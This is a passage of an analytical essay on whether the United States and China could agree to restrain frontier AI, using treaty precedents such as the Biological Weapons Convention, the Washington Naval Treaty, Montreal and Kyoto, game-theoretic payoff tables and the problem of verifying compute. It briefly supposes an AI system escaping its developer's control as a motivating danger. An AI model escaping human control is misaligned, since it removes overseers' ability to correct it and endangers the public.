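That year Boris Yeltsin, who had been party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident, told Bush that the American accusations were true. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* reports that Biopreparat had 50,000 staff at 52 sites. In April 1992 Yeltsin ordered the programme to end, but the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas conclude that officials did not obey, according to the encyclopedia entry *Soviet biological weapons program*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that Western officials still doubt that Russia is complying.

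The ban had been in force for 14 years before outsiders had good evidence of how extensively the Soviet Union was violating it. A secret AI project would need far fewer people and could hide inside a legal industry just as easily.

### Battleships by the ton

In Washington in 1922, Japan and the four other main naval powers agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. Japan later left the treaty openly.

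| | Battleships, total tons | Aircraft carriers, total tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France and Italy, each | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and, with a few exceptions, barred navies from starting any for ten years. The navies turned to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped the American, British and Japanese fleets of cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

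Many Japanese officers resented the treaty because it allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The R Street Institute argues that the other countries had by then designed their navies around limits Japan no longer accepted, so the treaty had favoured the country most willing to abandon it.

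That criticism of the Washington Naval Treaty is too harsh. Its battleship limits held for 14 years, although Japan and Italy built some cruisers over the weight limit. For most of that time the American navy was smaller than the treaty permitted because Congress would not pay for more ships. The treaty may have made that decision easier to defend, but it did not require it. Japan also gave the other parties two years' notice before withdrawing. An AI treaty would need a much shorter notice period, and two years' warning of an AI race might be worth less, since the leading models can change completely in that time.

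### Suspicion in Beijing

Some Chinese strategists distrust arms control as much as the American sceptics do, but for the opposite reason. According to McGuire, leading strategists in the Chinese military describe it as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to the Americans helped bring down the Soviet Union. In Beijing in 2026, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official for AI, mentioned the nuclear coordination that followed the Cuban missile crisis. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," as Beall recounts in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*.

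This account of the Soviet collapse is doubtful. A failing economy and national independence movements did far more than any treaty to end the Soviet Union, which had been spending ruinously on weapons. But Chinese negotiators will act on what they believe about the collapse, even if the history is wrong.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American company Anthropic, called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said that it would need China's cooperation. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, notes that Amodei's essay also presented AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. According to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook".

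China has some reason to suspect American proposals for a joint slowdown. The United States restricts China's access to chips and says openly that it intends to stay ahead, so a proposal from an American company to slow down together looks like a way to keep the current order. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thinks China sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and will not accept a pause that American firms have shaped, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Many people in China also find the danger remote. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes confidence that the government could simply shut down a rogue system and arrest those responsible.

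Beijing has not rejected every kind of restraint. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). Lim thinks China wants an equal part in setting the standards.

The reaction to Amodei counts against Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China strongly prefers AI arms control because it plans to cheat. A government with that plan should have welcomed an American offer to slow down. The reaction better fits McGuire's account, in which Beijing wants dialogue and the technology that might come with it, but avoids limits on itself.

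### Cheating, with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the encyclopedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention* lists the lack of any formal verification system among the treaty's main weaknesses. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The Soviet programme shows that a ban nobody checks can fail badly, but not that limits with inspectors would fail too. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors confirmed that the Soviet Union had destroyed its missiles. Those inspections ended in 2001, years before the breach that Washington later accused Russia of committing.

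The United States also gave up less under the convention than the sceptics imply. President Nixon had already renounced germ weapons in 1969, before the treaty, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. Soviet cheating was dangerous, but it never changed the balance of power. A hidden lead in AI might, so the sceptics' argument is stronger on this point.

How much a state can gain by cheating depends on how long it goes undetected. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each state gets 3 points a year if both restrain themselves and 2 if both race, and a state that restrains itself alone gets 1. Suppose a treaty would last ten years and the United States thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China will cheat from the start. Compared with both racing, the United States gains 10 points if China complies and loses 10 if China cheats and is never caught, so signing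 loses it 4 points on average. If it catches the cheating after one year and starts racing again, it loses only 1 point, and signing gains it 2.3 points on average. Distrust alone is therefore not a sufficient reason to refuse, unless one year of cheating would decide the race.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues that a pact could rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust. But inspections help only if governments act on the findings. Dodge and Hochberg cite the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany after the First World War. Allied inspectors reported many violations before they left in 1927, and their governments did very little in response. Unlike a deal between Washington and Beijing, that treaty was imposed on a defeated enemy. Still, an American president who had just announced a historic agreement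 might be equally slow to declare it broken.

Dodge and Hochberg write that inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing power, yet their own policy depends on strict controls on chips, including those already sold. They admit that some chips get past the present controls, and mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over servers containing restricted chips. If Washington can learn to trace chips well enough to keep them from China, inspectors could probably learn to count many of them too. The tasks differ, though, because an export control is useful even if it only slows a rival, while treaty inspectors have to detect cheating, including cheating that uses chips made in China.

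### Would a wider lead make China sign?

In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September, McGuire argues that past agreements on strategic weapons came either when the two sides were evenly matched or when one had decided that it could not win. SALT II, START and New START set equal limits. The INF Treaty favoured the United States because it banned land-based missiles, in which the Soviet Union was far ahead, but not those on ships and aircraft. Gorbachev accepted this because he thought his country could no longer afford the arms race.

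McGuire wants Chinese leaders to reach the same conclusion about AI. McGuire estimates that China will make only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and tighter export controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would comply because the United States could detect and punish cheating. McGuire rejects both letting China catch up in the hope that it behaves and waiting for a disaster to change its mind.

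There is some evidence that pressure works. Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of the American lead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Beall's Chinese contacts complained about American restrictions one after another and then asked to talk about managing risk. But agreeing to talk commits China to little, and Claude Mythos had just given China another reason to worry.

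Washington has not followed McGuire's advice consistently. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* records that it eased its controls on some AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200. It then tightened the rules on overseas data centres in November.

More pressure could also backfire. Sun (*The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, 2026) argues that chip shortages make Chinese companies more dependent on the state and so more willing to serve its priorities. Goldstein and Salib (*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 2026) also favour using economic threats to obtain an agreement, but think China will never accept one that leaves it permanently second. Chinese strategists have studied the Soviet retreat that McGuire offers as a model, and they see it as a mistake to avoid.

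A larger lead would also weaken the American motive for an agreement. McGuire's bargain requires the United States to accept at least modest limits on its own AI, and a government two years ahead would see as little reason to accept limits as American officials did in 1946. Trump, with a much smaller lead, already says he wants to leave AI "exactly where it is".

The naval treaty of 1922 partly contradicts McGuire's claim that no leading power has ever given up its advantage in this way, because the United States accepted equality with Britain when it could have outbuilt every other country. Japan's behaviour supports the claim better, since its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower ratio because he thought Japan could not afford a race with America. Twelve years later, the Japanese navy's new leaders disagreed with him.

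## Does restraint pay each side on its own?

Katō judged the naval treaty by what it would do for Japan, and many scholars think governments usually decide about treaties this way. If so, an AI agreement depends mainly on what the United States and China would each gain or lose from restraint.

### What two treaties promised the United States

Sunstein compared the Montreal and Kyoto protocols from the American side alone. The amounts below are in billions of 1985 dollars for Montreal and billions of 1990 dollars for Kyoto.

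| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all members comply | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal cuts, US acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, all members comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto cuts, US acts alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

Each dollar spent on the Montreal cuts was expected to bring Americans about $170 in benefits, or $65 if no other country made the cuts. Each dollar spent on Kyoto was expected to bring them about four cents. If these figures are right, the United States would have gained by cutting CFCs alone and lost from the Kyoto cuts even if every other member had complied, so neither treaty solved a prisoner's dilemma for it.

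The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) produced the Montreal figures. It projected that, without controls, ozone loss would kill more than five million Americans through skin cancer by 2165 and give cataracts to more than 25 million. Halving CFCs would reduce this to 200,000 deaths and two million cataract cases. The EPA then put a dollar value on each case and chose a low discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future benefits. The rate matters a great deal over such a long period, because a one-dollar benefit a century from now is worth 14 cents today at 2 percent a year and less than one cent at 5 percent.

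If the United States had acted alone, it would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. The EPA expected the world to lose 15.7 percent of its ozone by 2050 without controls, 10.4 percent if only the United States acted, and 1.9 percent under the treaty. By 2100 the losses would be 50 percent, 49 percent and 1.2 percent. Acting alone would still have been worth more than a trillion dollars to Americans, even though other countries' emissions would eventually have caused nearly the same ozone loss.

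The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who assumed that rich countries could trade emission allowances with each other. With worldwide trading, the American cost fell to $91 billion, and with no trading it rose to $852 billion. The benefits were small because Kyoto set no limits for China or India, and so would have lowered the temperature in 2100 by only 0.03°C. Sunstein got the zero for acting alone by assuming, not calculating, that American cuts would make no significant difference by themselves.

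Some evidence suggests that numbers like these influenced decisions. In 1987 the EPA favoured strict CFC controls, but the White House budget office was sceptical. A participant recalled that a major turning point in the debate was a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which found that the benefits of controls far outweighed the costs. For Kyoto, Sunstein claims only that senators and officials had a rough sense that the agreement would cost a lot and achieve little.

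By the same figures, Montreal was also good for the world and Kyoto was bad for it, so a perfectly unselfish American government might have joined Montreal and stayed out of Kyoto too. Sunstein concedes this and relies instead on the record of the deliberations, in which officials mainly discussed American costs and benefits.

### Two replies to Sunstein

Magraw (2008), who worked in the US government from 1992 to 2001, replied in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*. Magraw thinks that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis had much influence on US policy towards Kyoto. Each agency had its own mandate and its own attitude to such analysis. Magraw puts more weight on Congress's hostility to regulation and on the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry and dislike of international law. According to people who were present, President Bush told a member of Magraw's staff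 that he would not sign Kyoto because it wouldn't be "cool".

This testimony is useful, but it contradicts Sunstein less than it seems to. Oil companies opposed Kyoto because they expected it to be expensive, while DuPont had come to support limits on CFCs once it expected to sell substitutes. Magraw's better argument is that the Kyoto figures are calculated as if the process ended with the protocol. Developing countries had refused to accept targets until rich countries showed they would cut their own emissions, so Kyoto's value depended partly on what might follow it. A modest first agreement on AI could also be worth more than its immediate effect on safety if it led to something stronger.

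Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, accept that governments weigh domestic costs and benefits, but think the estimates leave out the best reason to act, which is to insure against catastrophe. Orszag directed the Congressional Budget Office at the time, and Dinan advised it on climate. Nordhaus and Boyer expected 2.5°C of warming to cost the United States only 0.45 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP), but estimated that a climate catastrophe would cost the United States and China about 22 percent each. Averaging makes such a loss look small, because a 2 percent chance of losing 22 percent comes to only 0.44 percent. Homeowners pay more for insurance than they would lose on average without it, and Orszag and Dinan suggest that governments could regard limits on emissions the same way. They add that a disaster large enough to ruin one region would hurt the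 others.

Sunstein suggested winning China over with a generous share of emission allowances. Orszag and Dinan also pointed out that Americans would then receive fewer, so improving the deal for China would make it worse for the United States. An offer to relax chip controls in return for Chinese restraint on AI would have the same drawback.

### Pushers and draggers

In 1994 the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed a simpler way to predict what a government will want from an environmental treaty, based on how badly the problem would hurt the country and how much it would cost to cut its own pollution.

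| | Restraint is cheap | Restraint is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Very vulnerable** | Pusher: demands strict limits | Intermediate: torn between the two |
| **Not very vulnerable** | Bystander: has little at stake | Dragger: resists limits |

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested this on the ozone talks and on European negotiations over acid rain. It also helps explain why Britain resisted limits on CFCs in the 1980s but favoured limits on greenhouse gases in the 1990s. CFC exports had been valuable to Britain, but by 1997 its greenhouse gas emissions were already 5 percent below their 1990 level, so a target of 8 percent below that level was not very demanding. Germany had the same target, and the decline of East German industry had already cut its emissions by 10 percent. National character or general concern for the environment would not easily explain why Britain changed sides.

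States without leading AI companies would give up the least by restraining AI, and some of them may become pushers, much as small island states were in the climate talks. The United States and China would both give up a lot, so they are intermediates if they think they are vulnerable to AI's harms and draggers if they don't. Nordhaus and Boyer expected moderate warming to cost China 0.22 percent of its GDP and India 4.93 percent, which gave both governments a rough idea of how vulnerable they were. The United States and China have no comparable estimate for AI.

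### Why large agreements tend to achieve little

A state that gains from a treaty may gain even more if it stays out while the others comply. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) worked out how many states can sustain such a treaty when nobody can force them to. When a state leaves, the remaining members in Barrett's model punish it by giving up their own restraint. They carry out this threat only if doing so leaves them no worse off than overlooking the departure.

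In the earlier example of ten states, a state loses 3 by making a cut, and each cut gives every state 1, including the one that made it. Four states can sustain an agreement in which each gains 1. If one leaves, the other three would only break even by continuing, so they stop, and the state that left gets nothing. Five states can't sustain an agreement, because if one leaves, the other four still gain 1 each by continuing. The state that left then gets 4 instead of the 2 it had as a member.

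If a cut costs 9 instead of 3, ten states gain only 1 each when all of them cut. But if one leaves, the other nine only break even and have no reason to continue. No state can free ride on the others' cuts, so all ten stay.

| Cost of a cut | Gain to each state if all ten cut | Largest agreement that holds | Total gain of all ten states under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 members | 28 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 members | 10 |

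In the first case, the ten states could have gained 70 in total if all had cut. They fall far short of that because cooperation is too valuable for the members to abandon in order to punish a deserter. Barrett concludes that nearly all countries will keep such a treaty only when it brings them little. Negotiators therefore tend to get either deep cuts from a few states or small benefits from many. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, similarly distinguish the shallow coordination governments have managed on climate from the deep cooperation they would need.

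Barrett also found that it makes little difference whether states usually keep their promises, because no custom obliges them to make any. In an agreement with many potential members, states that never join can be a larger problem than members that cheat.

Trade measures, which led states to join in the earlier example, help because members can use them to punish outsiders without harming the ozone layer or the climate. Barrett notes that the Montreal Protocol included such a threat and the Kyoto Protocol did not. Before India joined the Montreal Protocol, it had been planning to expand CFC production, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. *Earth stewardship* explains that Nordhaus later suggested a similar club for the climate, whose members would give each other trade benefits that outsiders would not get.

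Some economists have argued that treaties like Montreal only record what governments would have done anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty did more than that. This seems right for the treaty as a whole, because although the United States might have acted alone, China and India wanted money first.

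Barrett's theory implies that cooperation is easier to sustain between two states than among two hundred. In a two-state prisoner's dilemma, neither state gains by restraining itself alone, so each knows that if it abandons restraint, the other will too. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have this advantage, but it would leave other countries free to catch up, so the two would need some way to bring them in, such as control over the supply of chips. However, Barrett assumes that all states are identical, and a state with a large lead in AI might be willing to let the agreement fail.

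### Is the real conflict at home?

All these theories treat a country as one person weighing gains and losses. Aklin and Mildenberger (2018), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that the main conflict over climate policy is within countries, between groups that would gain from it and groups that would lose, such as coal companies and their workers.

Aklin and Mildenberger reasoned that if fear of free riding governed climate policy, governments would respond to each other's efforts and do little until a treaty dealt with free riders. They looked for both patterns in national policy data, archives and interviews with policymakers, and found weak evidence for either. Governments adopted climate policies whether or not other countries did, and with or without a treaty. Finland, for example, introduced a carbon tax in 1990, two years before the climate convention.

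Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, object that the standard theory of free riding does not predict either pattern. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by defecting whatever the others do, so a government that ignores the efforts of others is behaving as the theory predicts. A free rider may also make any cuts whose domestic benefits exceed their costs. If Kennard and Schnakenberg are right, the evidence does not show which of the two explanations is correct. Aklin and Mildenberger defended their view in a reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023).

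Domestic conflict explains something that national interest cannot, although the critics have a good point about the logic. The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice since 2016. Its policy reversed when the White House changed parties, which also changed whether oil and coal companies or supporters of clean energy had more influence. The country's vulnerability to warming and the cost of cutting its emissions changed far less often.

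### How fear of AI changes the game

A country that develops dangerous AI puts its own people at risk, as a country that produces CFCs does. A system that escaped its developer's control could well do its first damage at home. In that respect AI is closer to ozone than to climate change, where most of the harm from American emissions falls on other countries. But giving up CFCs was cheap, while giving up a lead in AI may mean forgoing great wealth and military power.

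In the next example, leaving disasters aside, each country gets a payoff of 3 if both restrain themselves and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. An AI disaster would subtract 100 from each country's payoff, whoever caused it, and each country that races adds equally to the chance of a disaster. The table shows country A's average payoff.

| Chance of disaster added by each racing country | Both restrain | A races alone | A restrains alone | Both race | A's best choice |
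|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Race, whatever B does |
| 1.5% | 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Do the same as B |
| 3% | 3 | 1 | −3 | −4 | Restrain, whatever B does |

In the middle row, each country that races lowers both countries' expected payoffs by 1.5. If B holds back, A gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −1.5 by holding back. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in the top row, an assurance game in the middle row and a harmony game in the bottom row. The rows differ only in the level of danger, and a change of two or three percentage points in a government's estimate of that danger is enough to move it from the top row to the bottom.

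Two governments that disagree about the danger may be in different rows. If Washington put the chance at 3 percent and Beijing put it at 0.5 percent, Washington would hold back alone and Beijing would race. Beijing would have no reason to sign an agreement, since it would get 3 with one and 3.5 without. A frightened government therefore has a motive to hide its fear while it bargains, but this makes it harder to convince its rival that the danger is real, which it also needs to do.

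Nobody knows which row is correct. The EPA could estimate future skin cancers because scientists had already estimated that losing 1 percent of the ozone layer would cause about 7,000 more cases a year. AI researchers have no similar estimate for losing control of AI. Experiments discussed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggest that uncertainty about where the danger begins may itself discourage cooperation.

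Even in the bottom row, restraint might not benefit the companies that build AI. Suppose a company expects to gain 1 from racing and would bear only a hundredth of the loss from a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 3 percent, the company's expected loss is 0.03, so it races, although its country would be better off if it stopped. Its government would have to restrain it by law, and the company could spend some of its profits lobbying against such a law. Aklin and Mildenberger's argument may therefore apply even more strongly to AI than to climate change.

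If the American government restrained its companies without waiting for China, it would mainly gain time, as it would have with CFCs. Chinese companies, which are some months behind, could catch up to where the Americans had stopped and then go further. A few months might still be valuable if researchers used them to make AI safer, but they would be worth less than the decades over which the EPA counted its benefits.

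### What would keep a state in an agreement?

A government that joins an agreement out of fear of AI may later decide the danger is smaller than it thought. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at how eight earlier sets of treaties dealt with members that changed their minds. The treaties mostly set out how a single state can leave, and none defines what success would end the whole treaty.

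| Treaty | When a member may leave | Notice | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | After about 14 years, for any reason | Two years | Japan |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | If extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | On similar grounds | Three months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | After three years, for any reason | One year | United States, twice |
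| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | On grounds like those of the ABM Treaty, but not during a war it is fighting | One year | Nobody |

The fact that no state has left a treaty is weak evidence that the treaty restrains its members. The Soviet Union never left the Biological Weapons Convention because it could cheat without leaving, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Requiring "extraordinary events" for withdrawal is also a weak constraint, since the state that wants to leave decides whether they have happened, though others may dispute its decision. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but the United States still considers it bound.

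Finke proposes terms for an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the computing power used to train an AI model. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier on four months' notice. Finke chose this notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to build one.

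A fixed end date weakens restraint. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side holds back because of what it would lose in later years by defecting, and in the final year it has no such losses to fear. Each side then expects the other to race as soon as the cap ends, so it has reason to prepare early. Finke warns that AI developers would prepare early if they were confident that the members would not renew the agreement. Uncertainty about renewal might therefore help sustain restraint.

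Some researchers have suggested that members of an agreement could hold keys to each other's AI chips and switch them off after a breach. Finke assumes that members will be unable to do this, and that a state that broke the agreement would mainly damage its reputation. That seems a weak deterrent between rivals who already expect the worst of each other. Barrett describes a stronger one, which is that the other side would start racing again. This works as long as a government prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so it would fail if one side came to believe that it could win the race safely.

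An AI treaty might also fail because of an election. Within a year of a new president taking office, the United States gave notice under the ABM Treaty in 2001 and announced its first withdrawal from Paris in 2017. George W. Bush wanted missile defences and Donald Trump wanted to help American industry; neither was responding to a fresh violation by a rival. AI companies held back by the treaty would have several years to find a candidate who agreed with them, and under Finke's terms the new president could take the country out in four months.

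## Can each side check the other without exposing its secrets?

A government that would gain from mutual restraint still has to know whether its rival is restraining itself. This can be difficult to check, and allowing the rival to check in return can be dangerous.

### Telling defence from attack

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis examined why states that only want to be safe often end up in arms races. A weapon that one state buys for protection can frighten its neighbours, who then arm themselves. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether other states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

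A line of forts helps a country defend itself but is no use for invading another. Where states can rely on defences like this, peaceful governments can recognise each other by what they buy, and an aggressor gives warning when it starts buying weapons suited to attack. Governments can also agree to ban weapons that are mainly useful for attack. The naval treaty of 1922 came close to such a bargain in the Pacific. Japan accepted a fleet too small to defeat the Americans far from Japan, and the United States promised not to fortify most of its Pacific islands, so each was less able to attack the other.

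Many weapons are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said the answer depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Jervis thought the worst case was one in which attack is easier than defence and the two look the same. Peaceful states then buy the same weapons as aggressors, and in a crisis they too have reason to strike first.

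AI for computer security may be close to that case. The same model can serve a defender or an attacker, and the data centre that runs it looks the same from outside either way, so a Chinese official who hears that Washington is building AI for cyber defence learns little about American intentions. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect attackers to have the advantage for some time, though they think defenders may eventually secure essential systems.

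### Why inspections can be dangerous

States seldom let a rival's inspectors in to prove their restraint. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see what an attacker would need to know.

In a simple version of their model, state A inspects state B. Each state gets a payoff of 3 while the agreement holds and 2 from an open arms race. If B cheats and A doesn't notice, B gets 6. If A notices, the race resumes and B gets 2. But A can break the agreement too and exploit what its inspectors have learned, such as where B's command posts are. A then gets 2 from the race plus a bonus that grows as inspections become more thorough.

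| Chance that inspectors catch cheating | B's payoff from cheating | A's payoff from exploiting the inspections, if they reveal few other secrets | The same, if they reveal many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 75% | 3 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

B has no reason to cheat if inspections have at least a 75 percent chance of catching it. If inspections reveal few other secrets, A always does better by keeping the agreement, so any inspections that meet this threshold will work. If they reveal many, A does better by breaking the agreement once the chance of catching B exceeds 50 percent. B will therefore refuse inspections that are good enough for A, and the two states will race although both would prefer not to.

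Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement would always be possible if inspections exposed no secrets, however tempting it is to cheat. If undetected cheating were worth 100 instead of 6, inspectors who caught it 99 percent of the time would still deter B. But this assumes that inspections can be almost perfect and that A can return to the race without having lost ground, and neither is certain for AI.

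Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors had to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived there, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

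Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and reporters could watch being built. They did not limit armies or aircraft, and checking such limits would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. That discovery might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

In the early 1980s the Americans proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own most secret factories. The INF Treaty's negotiators found a narrower method, a sensor outside a factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

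The recordings make Iraq the most convincing of these cases, although Saddam also planned to restart his programmes once sanctions ended, so he wasn't only protecting himself. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending better inspections would have prevented.

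Neutral inspectors, better remote sensors and more open societies would probably all make agreement easier. Openness is a problem for an AI agreement because the United States is much more open than China. Washington would therefore learn more from inspections than Beijing would, which gives Beijing more reason to refuse them, as Moscow did.

The fear of helping an attacker is also reasonable. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran let inspectors into its reactors and enrichment plants but gave them no such access to military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman reply that access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets, so Iran might have rejected a stricter deal. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors.

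### When civilian and military uses look alike

Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet governments have managed to limit some technologies. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that their success depends on how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart and how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, but if the technology is widely used, that access reveals much more than whether a state is complying.

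Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 weapons technologies. They found a "dead zone" where both problems occur, containing cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, space technology. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. The superpowers tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the Reagan administration feared that inspections would expose other American military and commercial secrets.

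Limits on a technology can become easier to verify over time. In 1964, a proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed partly because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. By the early 1970s, satellites could tell the two apart because only the missiles were in underground silos.

The table below applies the two questions to the main precedents and to AI. Because CFCs and carbon dioxide are not weapons, the relevant distinction for them is between what a treaty permits and what it forbids.

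| | Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | How widely do people use it? | Effect on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, from about 1970 | Yes. Silos look unlike space launch sites. | Narrowly, for nuclear strikes and space launches | Satellites were enough for the first limits |
| Nuclear material | Hardly. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. | Narrowly, in plants set apart from other industry | States accept inspectors, who see little else |
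| Chemical weapons | Hardly. Ordinary chemical plants use similar equipment. | Narrowly in armies, very widely in industry | Inspections, with protection for trade secrets |
| Biological weapons | Hardly. The same tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon. | Widely, in medicine, farming and industry | A ban without inspectors |
| CFCs | Partly. Air samples reveal leaks, but exempt production looks like forbidden production. | Fairly widely, but with few military secrets nearby | Countries report their own figures, and scientists sample the air |
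| Carbon emissions | They seldom need to. Fuel use gives a fair estimate of the total, whatever the fuel was for. | Throughout the economy | Checking is feasible, but limits are expensive |
| AI | Partly. A large data centre is visible, but its work is not. | More and more widely, in both armies and business | Depends on what the agreement limits |

Carbon dioxide emissions come from the whole economy and are still fairly easy to measure, so a technology can be widespread without being hard to measure. China resisted outside scrutiny at the Copenhagen climate talks, but the larger dispute was over who should bear the cost of cutting emissions.

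Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that inspectors will be unable to tell military AI from civilian AI without studying its inner workings, which states will refuse to reveal because the same methods serve so many other purposes. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. A ban on attacking hospitals with AI, for instance, would require no inspection of models, but a victim could respond only after the attack. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) also rates AI as less favourable to arms control than the successful nuclear, biological and chemical cases on most of eight dimensions, though these ratings are one author's qualitative judgment.

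The conclusion about AI goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's evidence. They studied 24 technologies, all weapons or the vehicles that carry them, and left out those that only make weapons work better, such as electricity. AI is mostly of that kind. An agreement also wouldn't have to separate military from civilian AI if it limited both. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motorised vehicles. Inspectors would not have had to tell lorry factories from tank factories, but the ban would have badly damaged the powers' economies. A limit on every large training run would likewise make cheating easier to detect but sacrifice civilian benefits.

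### What a rival could check today

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, therefore places AI somewhere between missiles in silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, which they can't detect.

| What to check | How | Usable now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Monitor the few factories and track sales | Yes, if the countries with factories agree | Misses chips already sold |
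| Large data centres | Satellites, construction records, spies | Yes | Can miss small or disguised sites |
| Power use | Grid records, cooling equipment | Yes | Suggests that chips are busy, but not with what |
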